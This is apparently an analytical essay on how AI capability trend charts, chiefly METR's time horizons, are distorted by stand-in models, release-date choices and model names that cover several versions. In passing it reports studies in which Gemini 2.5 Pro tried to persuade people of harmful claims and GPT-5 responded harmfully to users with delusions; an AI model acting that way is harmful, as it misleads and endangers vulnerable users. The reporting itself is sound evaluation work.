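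Ku and Siddiqui examined a replacement recommended by Groq, a company that runs open-weight models for customers. Groq advised users of Llama 3.3 70B to move to GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Siddiqui had already asked both models to approve or decline the same 50 cases, three times each. Their usual decisions differed in 19 cases (38%), and the approval rate fell from 46% with Llama to 12% with GPT-OSS. Chance variation explains little of this, since a model rarely changed its own answer between repetitions. Some of the difference may come from the settings, because GPT-OSS had a much larger limit on answer length and an explicit setting for reasoning effort. The comparison measures changed decisions, not ability, but it is a good reason to test a recommended replacement before treating it as equivalent.

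Overall, the evidence suggests that METR's stand-in for GPT-3.5 is probably somewhat better than the originals, while its stand-in for GPT-3 could be better or worse. There is no good evidence that either stand-in performs as well as, and no better than, what it replaced.

### The two errors, and which way they push the trend

METR could have plotted davinci-002 at its own release date in August 2023. If davinci-002 is about as capable as GPT-3, that would have presented an ability from 2020 as new in 2023, five months after GPT-4. The dates for GPT-3 and davinci-002 are 1,181 days apart, which is 5.7 doublings at METR's original rate of one every 207 days. A point on the trend line in 2020 would therefore be at about one-fiftieth of the line's value if it were moved to 2023. A chart restricted to frontier models would leave davinci-002 out at that date.

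Plotting the score at the original's date avoids that error but makes another possible. If h_s is the stand-in's time horizon and h_o the original's, the point is too high or too low by

log h_s − log h_o

on the chart's logarithmic scale. This is zero only if the two models perform alike.

GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are near the start of METR's chart. If their stand-ins are better than the originals, the early points are too high and the fitted line is too flat, so growth looks slower than it was. If the stand-ins are worse, growth looks faster than it was. These effects are reversed for models near the end of the chart. A stand-in changes the slope more when its point is further from the average date.

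The stand-ins can affect short stretches of the chart differently from the whole. METR measured GPT-2 itself, so if the stand-in for GPT-3 is more capable than GPT-3 was, growth from 2019 to 2020 looks too fast. If the stand-in for GPT-3.5 is more capable than GPT-3.5 was, the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 looks too small. An argument that progress sped up or slowed down around 2022 therefore depends more on the stand-ins than the average growth rate since 2019 does.

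METR's own scores put a rough limit on the error. The original GPT-3 was surely better than GPT-2, which has a horizon of 2 seconds, and it is hard to believe that it was better than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which has one of 36 seconds. GPT-3's plotted horizon of 9 seconds is about four times the first figure and a quarter of the second, so it should be off by no more than about two doublings. If the original GPT-3.5 models had been no better than davinci-002, their true horizon would be 9 seconds and the plotted one would be four times too long. Errors of that size matter, but they are much smaller than the 5.7 doublings that would come from using the stand-in's own date. So METR chose the right date, even though OpenAI's notices don't support the reason METR gave.

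The GPT-3.5 horizon of 36 seconds would be uncertain even if the original models could still be tested, because few tasks take about that long. The short tasks take 30 seconds at most, and most of the longer ones take over four minutes. Since gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct passed nearly all the short tasks and almost none of the longer ones, the fitted curve must cross 50% somewhere in between, but there is very little data to determine where.

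### How METR joined old scores to new ones

The problem came up again in January 2026, when METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others had been retired. METR also skipped models that had been far behind the frontier when they came out, and it left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because its new test software would have needed significant changes to run them.

OpenAI still offered both stand-ins at that time, so METR could have tested them on the new tasks if it had been willing to do the extra work. That is probably no longer possible. OpenAI scheduled davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct for shutdown on September 28, 2026, and by November they were no longer on its list of upcoming retirements. Anyone who now wants new scores for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would need to use other models in place of these two.

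METR ran the new tasks on o1-preview and a longer-context version of GPT-4's March 2023 snapshot before OpenAI withdrew both models in mid-2025. It must have collected those scores at least six months before publishing them. It tested these two models with its old software, Vivaria, and produced the other new scores with Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed.

Mixing results from Vivaria and Inspect could have introduced its own bias, so METR ran three models on the new tasks with both. GPT-4o's horizon was 6 minutes under Vivaria and 5 under Inspect, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 56 and 57, and o3's was 116 and 119. These differences are much smaller than the confidence intervals. The gaps were larger on the old tasks, where two of five models did significantly better under Vivaria, but the two rescued scores come from the new tasks.

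To cover the years before 2023, METR combined the old horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new horizons of later models. The combined trend has a doubling time of 196.5 days, compared with 195.8 for the old scores alone, and its points fit a straight line slightly less well.

The near-identical figures are weaker confirmation than they seem, because both lines use the same three earliest scores. Changing the suite halfway along the chart also changes the size of the increase at that point. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the horizon rose ninefold on the old suite, from 36 seconds to 5.4 minutes, but it rises less than sixfold in the joined series, from 36 seconds to 3.5 minutes.

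METR doesn't know how GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have done on the new suite. If their horizons would have dropped like those of the two GPT-4 snapshots, the early points in the joined trend are too high, and growth since 2019 was somewhat faster than the trend line shows. But the short tasks that largely determine the older models' horizons may have changed less than the longer tasks, which would make the error smaller.

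### Other ways to handle a missing model

The simplest alternative to a stand-in is to drop the point. Without GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, METR's chart would have GPT-2 in 2019 and then nothing until GPT-4 in 2023. Trends that begin in 2023 or later don't need the stand-ins, including the doubling times of 131 and 89 days that METR estimated in January 2026. Kwa and colleagues also fitted a trend without the short tasks, using only models from 2023 to 2025, and found a doubling time of 172 days. The difference from the full trend's 207 days was within the margin of error. The evidence for rapid growth since 2023 therefore doesn't depend on the stand-ins, but the claim that growth was steady from 2019 does, because a point at each end of a four-year gap can't show whether growth was steady in between.

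Chart makers can also reuse a score published while the model was available. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, for example, takes its figures directly from METR. A copied score is still the score of the model that was tested, so any copy of METR's series also contains its stand-ins for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

Reusing an old score works less well when it comes from different tasks. Researchers published many results for the original davinci before OpenAI withdrew it, but mostly on language exercises that have no task length in human working time. Small differences in method can also change a score greatly. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) tested davinci on judging the opinions expressed in restaurant reviews. With no examples in the prompt, davinci scored 10, and the researchers could interpret only 13% of its answers. With three examples, it scored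 99, and they could interpret every answer. If a chart compared davinci's score without examples to a later model's score with them, it would show a large improvement that came from the prompt. The Epoch Capabilities Index can use old scores more easily because it links benchmarks through the models they have in common, but it also needs scores obtained in comparable ways.

Testing a model before it retires is more reliable. Six months' notice is plenty for an evaluation that takes METR one or two weeks, though two weeks' notice for a preview model would be tight. But an evaluator can only run tasks that already exist. OpenAI is due to remove GPT-5 and o3 from its API on December 11, 2026, and the remaining GPT-4o snapshots on January 14, 2027. METR can keep these models' scores on its current suites, but if it writes a harder suite in 2027, it won't be able to test them on it, the same problem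 it had with GPT-3.

Evaluators can at least reuse old test runs. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, it removed 15 of the 170 old tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others. The other 115 make up about half of the new suite of 228. For 13 of these 115, METR changed only the estimated human time, which affects the fitted curve but not whether a model succeeded. A retired model's old runs on all 115 tasks remain valid, and METR could fit an approximate new horizon to them, provided it also fitted the available models on the same tasks to see how much the smaller set shifts the result. The estimate would be less precise than a full test, but it would describe the original model.

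Evaluators may still be able to use a model after its developer withdraws it from public service. Another company may keep it on its cloud for some months longer. OpenAI says it may in some cases sell customers dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, which they must negotiate with its sales team. Ku and Siddiqui note that retiring a model doesn't imply destroying its weights, and that developers could still arrange access for researchers or deposit the weights with a third party.

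Anthropic went further in November 2025, when it committed to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It could therefore make an old model available again, but it did not promise to let outsiders test one, which chart makers need. It would be enough for a developer to load each retired model for a week or two whenever an evaluator introduced a new test suite, without keeping it in service for customers all year.

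The stand-in could also be an open-weight model with a similar score, which no developer can withdraw. The index scores in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* include several close matches. The June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed model from Google, scores 146.2 (interval 143.7 to 149.4). Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, an open-weight model that Alibaba released five weeks later, scores 145.3 (interval 142.0 to 147.8). Evaluators tested both models while both were available, so the match is based on measured scores, unlike the match between GPT-3 and OpenAI's replacements for it.

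Similar index scores don't guarantee similar time horizons. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores 145.1 on the index, slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro. On METR's old suite, Kimi K2 Thinking has a horizon of 58 minutes, and the June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro has one of 40 minutes. If METR used Kimi K2 Thinking in place of Gemini, the data point would be about 45% too high, or roughly half a doubling. That error is smaller than the plausible errors for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and METR could correct for it on later suites because it has already measured both models on the same tasks.

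## How a changed date alters the estimated growth rate

Moving one model's release date by a few months hardly changes the estimated growth rate when the trend covers six years of models, but it can halve the estimate when the trend covers less than a year. This difference follows from the formula for a regression slope, and METR's published scores are enough to measure it.

### The effect of moving one point

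The calculation is simplest in doublings. Let t be a model's release date in days and y the base-2 logarithm of its time horizon, so that y rises by 1 whenever the horizon doubles. The slope β is then in doublings per day, and the doubling time is 1/β. Ordinary regression calculates the slope as

β = Sxy / Sxx

Sxx is the sum of (t − t̄)² over all the models, where t̄ is their average date. Sxy is the sum of (t − t̄)(y − ȳ), where ȳ is their average score.

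Suppose one model's date moves by a small number of days, δ, while its score stays the same. Then Sxy changes by δ(y − ȳ) and Sxx by about 2δ(t − t̄), so the slope changes by about

δ × [(y − ȳ) − 2β(t − t̄)] / Sxx

The point's residual, e, is its height above the fitted line, which means that y − ȳ = β(t − t̄) + e. Substituting this gives a shorter formula:

change in β ≈ δ × (e − β(t − t̄)) / Sxx

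For most points, β(t − t̄) is much larger than the residual, so the effect of a later date depends mainly on whether the model came out before or after the average date, t̄. Giving an early model a later date makes the line steeper, because the same rise in scores fits into less time. Giving a recent model a later date flattens the line, because the rise is spread over more time. Changing the date of a model near the average has little effect.

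If every date moves by the same number of days, the estimated growth rate doesn't change. A constant delay between finishing a model and releasing it therefore doesn't affect the estimate, but a delay that grows or shrinks over the years does.

A changed date alters the slope more in a short series because Sxx, the sum of the squared distances between each date and the average date, depends on both the number of models and the square of the period they cover. Halving the period while keeping the same spacing between models cuts Sxx to roughly an eighth, but only halves the distance from an end point to the average date. Moving an end point by a given number of days therefore changes the slope three to four times as much.

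### Nine models from METR's chart

The next table lists nine models' horizons on METR's original task suite. The scores for GPT-4 and later models come from METR's January 2026 comparison of old and new estimates. The calculations in the last column and the variants below apply ordinary regression to METR's scores. METR has not published these calculations.

| Model | Release date | Time horizon | Change in doubling time if the date moves 100 days later |
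|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 14, 2019 | 2 seconds | −5 days |
| GPT-3 (stand-in's score) | May 28, 2020 | 9 seconds | −4 days |
| GPT-3.5 (stand-in's score) | March 15, 2022 | 36 seconds | −1 day |
| GPT-4 | March 14, 2023 | 5.4 minutes | Less than 1 day |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | November 6, 2023 | 8.5 minutes | +1 day |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 24, 2025 | 56 minutes | +2 days |
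| o3 | April 16, 2025 | 94 minutes | +2 days |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 138 minutes | +2 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | 289 minutes | +2 days |

The fitted line has a doubling time of 191 days, close to the 196 days METR gets from a larger set of models on the same suite. The line accounts for 98.5% of the variation in the logarithms of the horizons (R² = 0.985).

Leaving out one model at a time shows which ones most affect the estimated doubling time. It is 181 days without GPT-2, 189 without GPT-3, 195 without GPT-3.5 and 196 without Claude Opus 4.5. Removing any of the other five changes it by little more than a day. GPT-3.5 is furthest from the fitted line, with less than half the horizon the line predicts, but it is too close to the middle of the series to change the slope much. GPT-2 is much closer to the line but has the largest effect because it is so far from the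 other models in time.

GPT-2's release date is also one of the most debatable. The next table changes one model's date at a time, replacing it with the date of another event in that model's history that a chart maker could reasonably have chosen.

| Model | Alternative date | Change | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Release of the full weights, November 2019 | 264 days later | 179 days |
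| GPT-3 | End of the waiting list, November 2021 | 539 days later | 179 days |
| GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 260 days later | 191 days |
| GPT-4 | End of training, taken as mid-August 2022 | 211 days earlier | 193 days |
| o3 | Announcement, December 2024 | 117 days earlier | 189 days |

None of these changes alone shifts the doubling time by more than 7%, but the effects can add up when a chart maker applies one rule to every model. If the rule dated each model from the day anyone could start using it or a close relative, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would take the later dates in the table, and the other six models would keep theirs. The doubling time would fall to 160 days, and yearly growth would rise from 3.8-fold to 4.8-fold.

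The effect is this large because the changed dates are all early in the series and all move in the same direction. OpenAI took a long time to open its first language models to everyone, while developers opened the later models in the table almost immediately. Changing only the dating rule moves the estimate just outside METR's 95% interval for the trend on this suite, which runs from 162 to 223 days.

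### Giving the stand-ins their own dates

METR used davinci-002 as a stand-in for GPT-3 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as a stand-in for GPT-3.5. If it had plotted them at their own release dates, August 22, 2023 and September 2023 (taken here as September 15), the GPT-3 point would have moved by more than three years and the GPT-3.5 point by eighteen months, but the estimated doubling time would have fallen only from 191 days to 186.

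The figure is similar, but the fit is much worse. R² falls to 0.75, and the points no longer look like steady growth. After GPT-2's 2-second horizon in 2019, the next point would be GPT-4's 5.4 minutes in March 2023. Models with horizons of 9 and 36 seconds would follow, then one of 8.5 minutes in November. davinci-002 would be at about one-thirtieth of the fitted line's value. A reader who took GPT-4 for an outlier could easily conclude that progress had almost stopped for four and a half years and then jumped.

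The slope doesn't change because GPT-2 largely fixes the lower end of the line, and the two stand-ins have moved close to the average date, where they have little effect on its slope. Without GPT-2, the same change of dates shortens the doubling time from 181 days to 114. Someone who checked only the doubling time for the full series could therefore miss a serious dating mistake that would be obvious on the plot.

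The formula for small moves predicts a doubling time of 154 days for the nine models, but the true figure is 186. The formula is wrong here because it treats Sxx as nearly constant, while moving these two points so far towards the middle cuts Sxx by more than a quarter.

Using the originals' dates, as METR did, avoids these problems, but a stand-in may still be better or worse than the original. The effect of an error in a score is easier to calculate. Raising a point by some number of doublings changes the slope by exactly that number times (t − t̄)/Sxx. If davinci-002 has twice the horizon GPT-3 had, the plotted point is one doubling too high, and correcting it lowers the doubling time from 191 days to 185. If it has half GPT-3's horizon, the correction raises the doubling time to 198 days. An error of two doublings, about the largest that seems plausible for GPT-3, would make the corrected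 doubling time 179 or 205 days. If the GPT-3.5 point is four times too high, correcting it gives 186 days.

These changes are modest for such large errors. GPT-2 again largely determines the estimated slope, because METR measured it directly and it comes before both stand-ins. Dropping GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 gives a doubling time of 195 days.

### Trends over a single year

Many readers care more about the current growth rate than the average since 2019, and estimating the current rate requires a short series. The last four models in the table came out within nine months of each other in 2025. A line fitted to those four alone gives a doubling time of 124 days. If the scores stay the same but o3 is dated to its announcement by OpenAI in December 2024, the doubling time becomes 178 days, and the implied growth per year falls from 7.7-fold to 4.1-fold.

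The December date is wrong for the version of o3 that METR tested, but someone who thought of o3 as a single model could easily use it. In the nine-model series, that mistake would change the estimated doubling time by two days.

Analysts draw conclusions from trends this short. In August 2025, shortly after GPT-5's release, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically, and concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than it had been. A line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and GPT-5 also gives a doubling time of 135 days. With o3 at its December date, the same three scores give 289 days, which would mean that progress had slowed well below its historical rate.

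Even with exact dates, four points are too few to estimate a growth rate precisely. The usual 95% interval for the slope of the line through the four 2025 models, calculated from their scatter around it, corresponds to doubling times from 82 to 256 days. Both dates for o3 give doubling times within that range. Kwa and colleagues expressed low confidence in their own 2024–2025 trend because it contained only seven frontier models. Kinniment and colleagues later found a doubling time of about 110 days, which fits the shorter estimate better, although they used harder tasks and newer models.

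Forecasts magnify differences in the estimated doubling time. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 289 minutes is 5.1 doublings short of one month, which METR counts as 167 working hours. Starting from that model's release, a doubling time of 124 days puts the one-month horizon in August 2027, and one of 178 days puts it in May 2028. In a longer forecast, Kwa and colleagues started from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, and calculated that a one-month horizon was 4.8 years away. A doubling time twice as long would add another 4.8 years, but halving o1's horizon would add only 0.6. A date error that changes the slope therefore matters much more to a distant forecast than an error that moves the whole line up or down.

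### Random errors in the dates

The examples so far change particular dates in a known direction. If dates are wrong at random, the errors make the line flatter on average. They spread the points out horizontally without adding any rise in the scores, so the same increase in capability seems to take longer. Statisticians call this attenuation. As a rough guide, the slope shrinks by the factor

Sxx / (Sxx + (n − 1)s²)

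where n is the number of models, Sxx uses the true dates, and s is the standard deviation of the errors in days.

Date errors of about two months (s = 60) would raise the nine-model doubling time by less than a day on average. For the four models of 2025, they would raise it from 124 days to about 154, and one-month errors would raise it to about 131. The approximation is crude for so few points, and in any single chart random errors can shorten the doubling time instead.

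The result also depends on the kind of error. Attenuation, the flattening of the estimated slope, occurs when the recorded date equals the right date plus unrelated noise. Release delays that vary at random fit this description fairly well if the right date is the day a model was finished. Epoch AI's practice of entering the 15th when only the month is known produces a different kind of error. The true dates are scattered around the recorded one, which adds noise to the slope of a straight-line regression but doesn't flatten it on average.

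Dating errors are often systematic. The public got access to GPT-2 and GPT-3 late, so using access dates moves these early points later on the chart and steepens the line. A general correction for attenuation would not remove this effect, so a chart maker would do better to rerun the regression with each plausible set of dates.

### Comparison with other sources of uncertainty

METR's published checks vary almost every input except the models' release dates. Besides calculating a confidence interval, Kwa and colleagues tested how much their forecast of when models will reach a one-month horizon depends on several choices. For each source of uncertainty, they made 10,000 random changes to the data, resampling the tasks, runs or models, altering the weights and settings of the curve fits, or adding noise to the human task times. The central forecast was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about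 two years wide.

Resampling the models comes closest to testing the dates, since some samples leave out GPT-2 or o3. But every model that stays in a sample keeps its assigned date, so resampling can't reveal a wrong date. An appendix to the paper lists checks on a slightly earlier version of the analysis, including one that uses estimated training dates instead of release dates. Kwa and colleagues describe the results of these checks as largely robust, but they give no doubling time for the one using training dates.

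Dating a model too early has roughly the same effect on the slope as overstating its horizon. The equivalent overstatement, in doublings, is the number of days divided by the doubling time. With a doubling time of 191 days, o3's 117 days correspond to 0.61 doublings, or a horizon that is 53% too long. At the latest doubling time of about 110 days, they correspond to a horizon slightly more than twice the correct length. So as growth speeds up, chart makers need more exact dates to keep the same accuracy.

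The conversion also works in reverse, from a change in time horizon to a number of days. In a March 2026 note, METR estimated how much various choices in its analysis affect the 50% time horizons of recent models. The next table converts these estimates to days on the horizontal axis.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on recent horizons | Equivalent at 191 days per doubling | Equivalent at 110 days per doubling |
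|---|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 either way | 191 days | 110 days |
| Leaving out the public tasks | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, little change for most others | 141 days | 81 days |
| Shape of the curve relating task length to success | Up to 35% lower | 119 days | 68 days |
| Noise in the human task times | Perhaps 30% lower, possibly 0 to 60% | 98 days | 57 days |
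| Correcting a mistake in the curve fits | Up to 20% lower | 61 days | 35 days |

For a single model, choosing between an announcement date and a release date four months later matters about as much as METR's choice of success curve. The choice of curve can greatly affect the horizons of the strongest models. Models sometimes fail very easy tasks, and those failures make METR's logistic curve shallower. When METR counted every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

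Date errors matter more, relative to horizon errors, when estimating the growth rate, because an error that affects all the horizons alike leaves that rate unchanged. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed little. An error in o3's date affects only o3, so it can change the estimated growth rate.

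Some errors in the scores change the slope of the line because they grow with capability. The mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had inflated the horizons of strong models most, and all nine scores used above predate the correction. If the four 2025 models' horizons all fell by the full 20%, the nine-model doubling time would rise from 191 days to 197. ErnestScribbler names another possible error of this kind that can't be tested with the public data. If METR's stronger human testers did the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks are too short relative to the rest, which would affect the doubling time.

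METR's change of tasks in January 2026 had a larger effect than any of these. The doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which makes the growth rate 26% higher. For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. The sets of models used before and after the change were not quite identical, and the intervals for the since-2023 estimates overlap widely (129 to 211 days and 107 to 161). Still, most of the change came from the tasks, since the models' release dates stayed the same.

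A single debatable date therefore matters less than the choice of tasks when a trend covers several years, but it can matter more when the trend covers only one. Changing o3's date lengthened the doubling time for the 2025 models by 44%, while the new tasks shortened the post-2023 doubling time by 21%.

### Whether the data can settle the shape of the curve

All of these calculations assume that the logarithm of the horizon rises in a straight line. Other shapes are possible and can lead to very different forecasts. METR rejected a straight line through the raw horizons and a hyperbolic curve because both fitted poorly, and an S-shaped curve because it saw no sign of growth slowing. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential, so small differences in the data can greatly change the estimate of where it levels off.

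That rules out the most extreme alternatives but not milder ones. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four shapes to METR's newer suite: steady exponential growth, two curves that can accelerate, and one that levels off. Unlike METR's method, the analysis allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. All four predicted held-out results about equally well but gave different forecasts for when models would reach a one-month horizon. The exponential reached it in September 2028 on average, one of the accelerating curves reached it in November 2027, and the curve that levels off almost never reached it.

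The first two forecasts are ten months apart, about the same as the nine-month difference that changing o3's date made to the forecast from the four 2025 models. The shape of the curve matters more for forecasts further ahead. For a horizon of 125 years of work, the same two curves give dates of July 2032 and December 2029, which are two years and seven months apart.

Replying to the analysis, a METR researcher argued that older models should narrow the choice, and guessed that the exponential and a slightly accelerating curve would fit the data since 2019 best. Adding the older scores still left all four shapes fitting about equally well. With those scores included, growth was visibly slower before about mid-2024 and faster after it, a bend that none of the smooth curves followed closely.

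Release dates affect how much a trend appears to accelerate. METR's time horizons doubled every 216 days on average from GPT-2 to the November 2023 version of GPT-4, and every 147 days from there to Claude Opus 4.5. METR measured all three models directly, so this comparison involves no stand-ins. But if GPT-2 is dated by the release of its full weights, the first figure falls to 183 days, and the apparent acceleration is only about half as large. Someone looking for a change in the growth rate would need to check that it still appears when the first model is dated differently.

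The vertical scale could also produce a bend. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, so a small gain in ability can carry a model's horizon through that range. On METR's first suite, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of about 9 minutes, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had one of 29. Some of the fast growth in 2024 may have come from models crossing this range. That wouldn't explain rapid growth at horizons of several hours, where Nguyen and Fithian found a nearly linear relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time.

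Ge and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve with its fastest growth in June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but they acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable. They measured errors in minutes, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 all have horizons under a minute, so a curve could be wrong by a factor of ten for each of them without adding much to the total. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a tenfold error the same weight at any horizon. Ge and colleagues say their aim is to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, not to make their own forecast.

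Later models provide a better test of the fitted curve. An S-shaped curve of this kind is at half its ceiling when growth is fastest. The fitted curve reached that point in June 2025, between o3's 94 minutes and GPT-5's 138 minutes, so its ceiling must be below about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours is far above that, even allowing for the change of suite.

The newest evidence favours acceleration. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found capabilities advancing at about twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. This doesn't establish the shape of the curve, because a smooth acceleration and a sudden switch to a faster exponential can look the same over a year or two. Kwa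 and colleagues note that an AI able to do every task a human expert can would have an infinite time horizon. If developers ever build one, the time horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential, but we can't tell when from present scores.

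## Several versions under one name

A regression takes one date and one score for each model, but developers often sell several models under one name. If a chart maker looks up the day a name first appeared, then tests the model it refers to now, they may pair an old date with a newer model.

### How a name comes to cover several models

Dated snapshots cause the least trouble. OpenAI gave the March and November 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 separate identifiers in its API, so testers could choose between them.

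Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and then, on October 22, released an upgraded model under the same name. The API identifiers contained the dates, but articles and tables often give only the product name. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, set at 130 points, is one of the two models that fix the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Epoch AI's *FAQ* doesn't specify which version.

Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro twice while it was still a preview. The first preview is dated March 25, 2025, the second May 6, and a third followed in June. Google reported that the June preview gained 24 points on LMArena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers. A 24-point lead means winning about 53% of votes against the predecessor. Epoch AI gives the March version an index score of 144.6 and the June version 146.2, with overlapping intervals. The versions differed more in behaviour. *It's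 the Thought that Counts* (2025), a study of whether models will try to persuade people of harmful claims, reported its early results to Google and found that a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro made far fewer such attempts.

Even a dated identifier does not guarantee which model will answer. Programs specify a model by name in each API request, but the developer decides which model that name reaches. When Google released the May preview, Kilpatrick (2025) announced in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* that the March version "now points to the most recent version". After that, anyone who requested the March model by its date got the May one.

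Google defines several kinds of address. Those ending in "latest" switch to each new release, while stable ones "usually don't change". Google's example of a stable address is gemini-3.5-flash, which it redirected to a newer model in October 2026. The table lists four redirections, taken from Kilpatrick's announcement and Google's public change log. The last column shows the error that would result from testing the address after the redirection and plotting the score at the old model's date.

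| Address | Date of the original model | Model that answers after the redirection | Date of that model | Days too early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March preview | March 25, 2025 | May preview | May 6, 2025 | 42 |
| gemini-3-pro-preview | November 18, 2025 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 19, 2026 | 93 |
| gemini-3.5-flash | May 19, 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 21, 2026 | 63 |
| gemini-3.7-flash | August 13, 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2, 2026 | 20 |

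Google announced all four, but a testing program that used the old address would have kept running. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that DeepSeek's address deepseek-chat had covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. They examined nine developers that sell access to their own models. All nine offered some dated or versioned identifiers, but only two published a central list of which snapshot each general name currently referred to. None of the seven that also run a chatbot disclosed which snapshot the chatbot was using.

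### Studies of models that change

The best-known study of the problem is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). It compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks, including mathematics, programming, medical exam questions and visual puzzles. In one task, the models had to decide whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half of them were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

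Most of the fall in accuracy came from a change in how GPT-4 responded to one instruction, so the model had not necessarily become worse at arithmetic. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, which the March snapshot usually provided and the June snapshot skipped. The average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. The June snapshot called almost every number composite, which was correct half the time. When the prompt didn't ask for reasoning, the two snapshots' accuracy differed by less than nine points.

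Chen and colleagues compared snapshots that OpenAI had labelled with different dates, so their results don't show that OpenAI changed a model secretly. Abraham and Bucknall use the term "silent update" for a change that affects users but that the developer hasn't publicly linked to a named version and a date. Later researchers have looked for such changes directly.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect changes in a model served through an API. It works only with APIs that return the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens. The researchers sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 addresses at ten providers, over more than four months, and checked whether these probabilities shifted. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none at OpenAI's 19 addresses. The method can't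 distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, but the results suggest that OpenAI's addresses were fairly stable. For open-weight models, a tester can avoid the problem by downloading the weights instead of relying on a hosting company.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), which tested how chatbots respond to users with delusional ideas, found a change that is harder to explain. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as many harmful behaviours as helpful ones when accessed through the API. In October, under the same name, the ratio was roughly reversed. The August results came from an earlier benchmark's own run, so a difference in procedure could have contributed, but GPT-4o's results hardly changed between the same two runs. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) criticises studies of this kind, including Chen and colleagues',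 for not stating how small a change they could detect.

A change can also be temporary. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), Anthropic disclosed three bugs that had affected Claude Sonnet 4's performance in 2025, one of which misrouted up to 16% of requests. When researchers questioned Claude Sonnet 5 daily through its chat interface in September 2026, it gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January 2026 on six days, then went back to January. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports that its comments on those days were longer and its ratings of proposed reforms lower, although its ratings of presidential actions hardly changed. A model's description of itself is weak evidence, but the differences in its comments and ratings suggest that something in the service did change.

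Most of this work measures tone, opinions or willingness to help. It shows that a name doesn't reliably identify which model answered, but gives little indication of how much a time horizon would change.

### A late score at an early date

METR's two GPT-4 snapshots provide a measured example. On the original task suite, the March 2023 snapshot has a horizon of 5.4 minutes and the November snapshot one of 8.5. Suppose a chart has a single point called GPT-4, with the November score at the March date. The point is then 57% too high, or

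log₂(8.5 / 5.4) ≈ 0.65 doublings

and the chart shows the public using a capability in March that, as far as METR's scores show, OpenAI first offered in November.

The effect on the growth rate depends on the rest of the chart. For a short trend through GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, ordinary regression gives a doubling time of 180 days with the correct score for March and 207 days with the November score. The doubling time is longer because an early point that is too high flattens the line, and a stand-in that is too capable has the same effect.

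On METR's January 2026 suite, where the two snapshots' horizons are 3.5 and 3.6 minutes, the same mistake changes the five-model doubling time only from 151 days to 152. The original scores were also uncertain, with intervals of 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for the March snapshot and 4.0 to 16.1 for the November one. So nobody can infer the size of the error from the 237 days between the snapshots. Measuring it requires access to both versions, which is impossible once the developer retires one.

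### Epoch AI's merging rule

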